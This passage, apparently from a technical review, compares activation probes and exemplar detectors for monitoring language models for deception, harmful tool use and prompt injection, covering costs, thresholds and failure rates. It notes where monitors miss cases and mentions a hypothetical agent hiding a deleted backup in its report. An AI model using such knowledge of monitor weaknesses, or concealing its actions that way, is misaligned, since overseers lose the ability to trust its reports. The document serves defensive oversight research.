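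Three guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, did no better than guessing. But the mean-difference direction, estimated from other pairs, ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly using those models' activations, and up to 98% using the activations of general-purpose language models. The direction did little better than guessing when the researchers removed the same information from the description of a tool that the agent never called, so missing text alone does not explain its accuracy.

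This is one of the better results for a prototype detector in the literature on harm, and stored examples could easily fail here. Suppose that trajectories about different tasks are at least 10 apart, while the safe and unsafe versions of a task differ by 1 in a direction perpendicular to the differences between tasks. A new unsafe trajectory could then be 10 from a stored unsafe one and 10.05 from its safe twin. Small accidental differences could decide which is closer, so a vote among neighbours would be close to chance. The mean difference avoids this problem because it cancels whatever the two versions of each task have in common.

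However, ranking the two trajectories in a pair is easier than setting one threshold for all trajectories, because both members of a pair share the same task. Jiao and Anderson also ran tests that are closer to what a monitor has to do. They trained a logistic regression probe on trajectories from six benchmarks and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories, on a scale of 0 to 100. Guessing gives about 50 when the classes are balanced.

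The table gives the results for a probe on Qwen3-4B. AgentDoG, the best guard model tested, has the same number of parameters and received no further training after its release. Its scores come from the same trajectories as those in the middle column.

| Benchmark | Probe, benchmark in training | Probe, benchmark left out | AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
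| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Mean | 80.7 | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The probe lost 18 points on average when a benchmark was missing from its training data. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 81.6 to 58.3, below AgentDoG. A more complex version that combined several layers scored higher, at 65.7 on Qwen and 63.5 on Llama, but it also fell by more than 20 points on both. Linear probes for harm therefore struggle with unfamiliar data much as linear probes for deception do.

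Some of the loss may come from the labels, since the benchmarks define "unsafe" differently. Some may come from the threshold, because macro-F1, unlike AUROC, depends on it.

AgentDoG is hard to beat on some of these benchmarks. ATBench was built with the same method as AgentDoG's training data, so ATBench was less new to AgentDoG than to the probe.

### Two kinds of harm in one score

Jiao and Anderson also found that the mean-difference directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use had a cosine close to zero in most layers. As the deception results showed, a low cosine can be misleading, for instance when too few examples make both directions unreliable. To check for this, they split the pairs for each kind of harm in half and estimated a direction from each half. The directions from the two halves agreed closely, with cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. Each direction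 also ranked pairs of its own kind better than pairs of the other kind.

So harmful content and unsafe tool use are largely separate in these models. A detector trained on only one should often miss the other.

In Jiao and Anderson's probe, 23 of the 2,560 numbers in an activation accounted for half of the difference in score between safe and unsafe tool use, but only 11% of the difference for harmful content. As with types of deception, a single linear probe can still detect both if it is trained on both.

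### The geometry of refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. They subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones and found that the resulting direction controlled whether the models refused. A prototype detector would use this same direction.

In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that affected refusal. A cone contains every direction that results from adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. They also found several directions that affected refusal independently of one another. The direction between the averages is therefore one of many that affect refusal.

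Also in 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent a request's harmfulness along a different direction from refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse it. The mean difference between harmful and harmless requests can mix the two directions, because models usually refuse the harmful ones. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, which are atypical and rare in an ordinary training set.

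The distinction matters for detectors that look for signs of refusal. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's hidden states with a vector that represents refusal. When Azov and colleagues tested this detector on a model that reads text and images, it caught 83% of the harmful requests in text but only 30% of the text injections. One would expect this gap if many injections contain no request that the model would normally refuse.

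HiddenDetect's results varied widely by source. It caught 1% of the injections in BoolQ passages and 2% of those in Dolly instructions, but 88% of those in hotel reviews. It also missed all 200 FigStep jailbreaks, which do make harmful requests, but in images. The model may not have reacted to text in those images as it would to typed text, or the threshold may have been wrong for them. Either way, this kind of detector depends on the model recognising the problem first.

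## What do the designs cost to run, correct and update?

Deception is probably rare in ordinary use, and a monitor for rare events raises mostly false alarms unless its false-alarm rate is very low. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged exchanges for each real case. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one honest exchange in 11,000.

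These two probes have nearly the same AUROC. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, it is 0.995 for the first and 0.9998 for the second.

At such low rates, rare kinds of harmless text matter as much as rare kinds of deception. If 1% of exchanges are harmless role-play and a prototype detector flags all of them, those exchanges alone cause about 10,000 false alarms. Storing examples of role-play could prevent most of these, but it also makes lies inside role-play easier to miss.

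### Thresholds don't travel well

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether probes could predict if an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the text its tools returned. The agent attempted each task ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao labels the test insufficiently supported because it fell short of a preset minimum of 40 unsafe tasks, but even if the first probe had caught two more, it would have missed 38 of 40.

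Repeated attempts raise the false-alarm rate, as running several probes does. A probe that flags 5% of safe attempts will flag at least one of ten independent safe attempts about 40% of the time. If reviewers handle whole tasks, the developer should set the threshold using the highest score in each task.

The developer also needs enough honest tasks. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the chance that $m$ independent honest tasks all stay below it is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, a developer who sets the threshold at the highest of $m$ honest scores needs

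$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The calculation requires 59 honest tasks for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Honest tasks are plentiful, so even 30,000 is feasible, but the calculation assumes that future traffic resembles the sample.

A threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate on one set of data often does not do so on another. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe Iris, a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. They set the threshold so that Iris flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in their validation data. At that threshold, it flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work, 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment and about 19% of harmless conversations from a company that specialises in attacking models. The last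 figure has a wide margin of error.

Exemplar detectors also need their threshold reset when they are moved to a new model. After Azov and colleagues moved SALLIE, their nearest-neighbour detector, changing only the threshold raised its F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98.

### The probes that developers have described

The table follows a comparison by Alfano and colleagues. The developers' probes in it are all trained classifiers, and none compares a case with stored examples. "Attention" here means a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations.

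| Developer | Score for each token | How the probe combines tokens | What each training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear | Running average | One turn |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Attention within short windows, then the highest value | Whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention, with older tokens counting less | One turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | A memory that the probe updates at each token | One passage |

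The designs differ mainly in how they pool across tokens, and the results for Gemini suggest why. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short texts and tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. The probe they selected, which takes the highest average over windows of ten tokens, missed 3%. A linear probe with a running average missed 2%, but it flagged 14% of harmless long texts and 75% of harmless multi-turn discussions of security.

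When choosing thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question two-fifths as heavily as a missed attack. A developer who stores examples would also have to decide which harmless cases matter most.

The Google DeepMind and Reflection AI probes are meant to detect help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI also uses probes to look for misbehaviour by its own models, which is closer to deception. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages for monitoring the company's internal traffic: activation probes, a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

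### How a cheap probe hands over doubtful cases

A first stage can have a high false-alarm rate if its alarms only trigger a second check. In the earlier example, suppose the first stage passes on 95 of the 100 deceptive exchanges and 5% of the honest ones (49,995). If the second check catches 95% of the deceptive exchanges it receives and flags 1% of the honest ones, the result is 90 true alarms and 500 false ones, compared with 9,999 false alarms for the single probe. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher than 500, because the honest exchanges that reach the second check are the ones that look most deceptive.

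Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first used a small language model to screen all traffic and a larger one to check the roughly 10% that the small one flagged. The small model accounted for about 77% of the compute because it had to read everything. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening, and the second check combines a probe with a language model. This cut compute about eightfold. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. During more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

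The Gemini system uses two thresholds and sends an input to a language model only if its probe score falls between them. One combination of probe and language model made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The polynomial probe of Oldfield and colleagues applies the same idea within one detector, and performs about as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than a linear probe.

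Staging helps with exceptions only if the first stage gives them intermediate scores. In the two-dimensional example, plain answers scored 0 on the mean-difference probe, concealments 2.8, role-play 7.8 and blunt lies 13.2. If a developer sent every score between 2 and 10 to a second check, it would receive only the concealments and role-plays, the two groups the probe misclassifies. An exemplar detector could then tell the two apart. But if concealments also scored close to 0, the second check would have to cover the plain answers too, and staging would save very little computation.

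### One direction or 64,000 stored vectors

An activation in Beam has 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe needs 5,120 multiplications per token. A prototype detector with plain squared distance needs the same number, since it reduces to one direction. A mixture with ten centres needs about ten times as many, and an exemplar detector needs 5,120 for each stored example.

Running an exemplar set does not necessarily take much compute. Iris has about 350,000 weights, so running it takes roughly as much arithmetic as comparing an activation with 70 stored examples. Storing a few hundred examples of deception would be feasible.

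A large store of examples requires substantial computation and memory. For images on Gemma-3, SALLIE compares an input with almost 64,000 examples at each of 17 layers, which takes about 2.8 billion multiplications. The stored vectors would fill more than 5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Azov and colleagues measured 1,024 milliseconds for this search on an ordinary processor. Compressing each activation to 64 numbers cut the time to under 50 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy.

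SALLIE searches once per input, before the model replies. At 50 milliseconds per search, checking every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 50 seconds. Graphics processors or approximate search would reduce this time considerably, but a large store is still better suited to a second stage than to checking every token.

Even a probe that needs little computation can slow a service down. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the Iris probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe ran on a fifth processor, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20%.

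### After an incident

Suppose a coding agent's report hides the fact that it deleted a backup, and the monitor misses it. With an exemplar detector, the developer can store that report immediately, and the detector may then catch close copies. With a prototype averaged from 100 deceptive reports, adding the new report moves the average only about 1% of the way toward it, so the detector will probably miss the next similar report too.

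However, one stored example may not be enough. With SALLIE's strict image threshold on Gemma-3, a new kind of attack far from the other stored attacks would need at least 11 examples, though one could be enough with the much looser threshold on Phi-3.5.

Retraining a linear probe is quick if the developer has saved the activations. Testing it takes more work, because a new direction can change how the probe classifies any exchange, not only those that resemble the incident that prompted the retraining. The developer has to reset the threshold and check that the probe still catches what it caught before. Retraining a nonlinear probe also adds some randomness. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

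A mixture detector is a compromise. The developer can add a centre for the new kind of deception without changing the others, then test mainly the region around the new centre.

None of these shortcuts works when the monitored model changes. A new model produces different activations for the same text, so the developer has to run the stored examples or training transcripts through it and reset the threshold. Models can also be trained in ways that weaken activation monitors.

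### Finding and fixing a wrong label

In an exemplar set with high sensitivity, one honest report stored as deceptive could cause 1,000 false alarms per million exchanges if one exchange in a thousand closely resembles that report.

A wrong label is easier to find in an exemplar set than in a linear probe. The false alarms it causes all have the mislabelled example as their nearest neighbour, so a reviewer can look up that example and stop them at once by correcting its label. In a linear probe, a wrong label changes the weights slightly, and the resulting errors don't show which label caused them.

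Missed deceptions are harder to trace than false alarms, because no alarm prompts anyone to look. If a labeller marks a concealment as honest, an exemplar detector may miss every similar concealment. Auditing a random sample of unflagged exchanges would rarely help when only one in 10,000 is deceptive. Sampling exchanges that score just below the threshold would work better, although it would miss deceptions with very low scores.

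Trained probes can overcome some errors in their training labels. Iris flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless within harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of passages in wholly harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages, many seemed harmful. The same labelling process had produced the training data, so the probe seems to have learned a rule more accurate than some of its labels. A single-nearest-neighbour detector would have repeated the wrong label whenever the closest example was mislabelled.

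Wrong labels also make it hard to measure a very low false-alarm rate. If 0.74% of the test cases labeled honest were deceptive, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.74%. That is about 80 times the rate needed for half of the alarms to be real in the opening example.

### What a reviewer can see

An exemplar detector can show a reviewer the stored cases that caused an alarm, such as five earlier concealments with their transcripts. This is probably its clearest practical advantage, though the reviewer still has to work out what the cases have in common. They may be close in activation space because they share a format or programming language. A mixture detector can show typical members of the nearest cluster, which is less specific.

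A linear probe can show which tokens scored highest. Iris does this too, and in 56% of harmful test conversations its first alarm fell within the first harmful passage. Token scores show a reviewer where to look, but not why the passage scored highly. A developer could retrieve the training examples nearest to the flagged activation, but they would not explain the probe's score, which depends only on its weights. The polynomial probe can attribute its score to combinations of neurons, but most reviewers would need someone to explain what those neurons respond to.

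Another option is to translate the activation into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct it from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that the descriptions can contain invented details. Each one also takes hundreds of tokens to generate. The descriptions could help a reviewer assess a few hundred alarms, provided the reviewer checks them against the transcript.

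### Stored vectors from users

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions produced by the same translation method revealed traits the model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation. Stored activations are therefore not anonymous, and those from real conversations need much the same protection as the conversations themselves.

Prototypes and linear probes keep much less information about any one person than exemplar sets do, because they combine many conversations. If a user asks for their data to be deleted, the developer can remove that user's vectors from an exemplar set immediately, but has to recompute the average for a prototype or retrain a linear probe.

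In practice the difference is smaller, because retraining any of these detectors for a new model requires the original transcripts. More than half of the conversations used to train Iris came from deployment. A developer who deletes the transcripts and keeps only the vectors protects users somewhat better, but has to rebuild the store from other data when the model changes. Synthetic transcripts would avoid both problems, but the detector might learn the style of the model that wrote them. Kramár and colleagues used real traffic after removing personal information.
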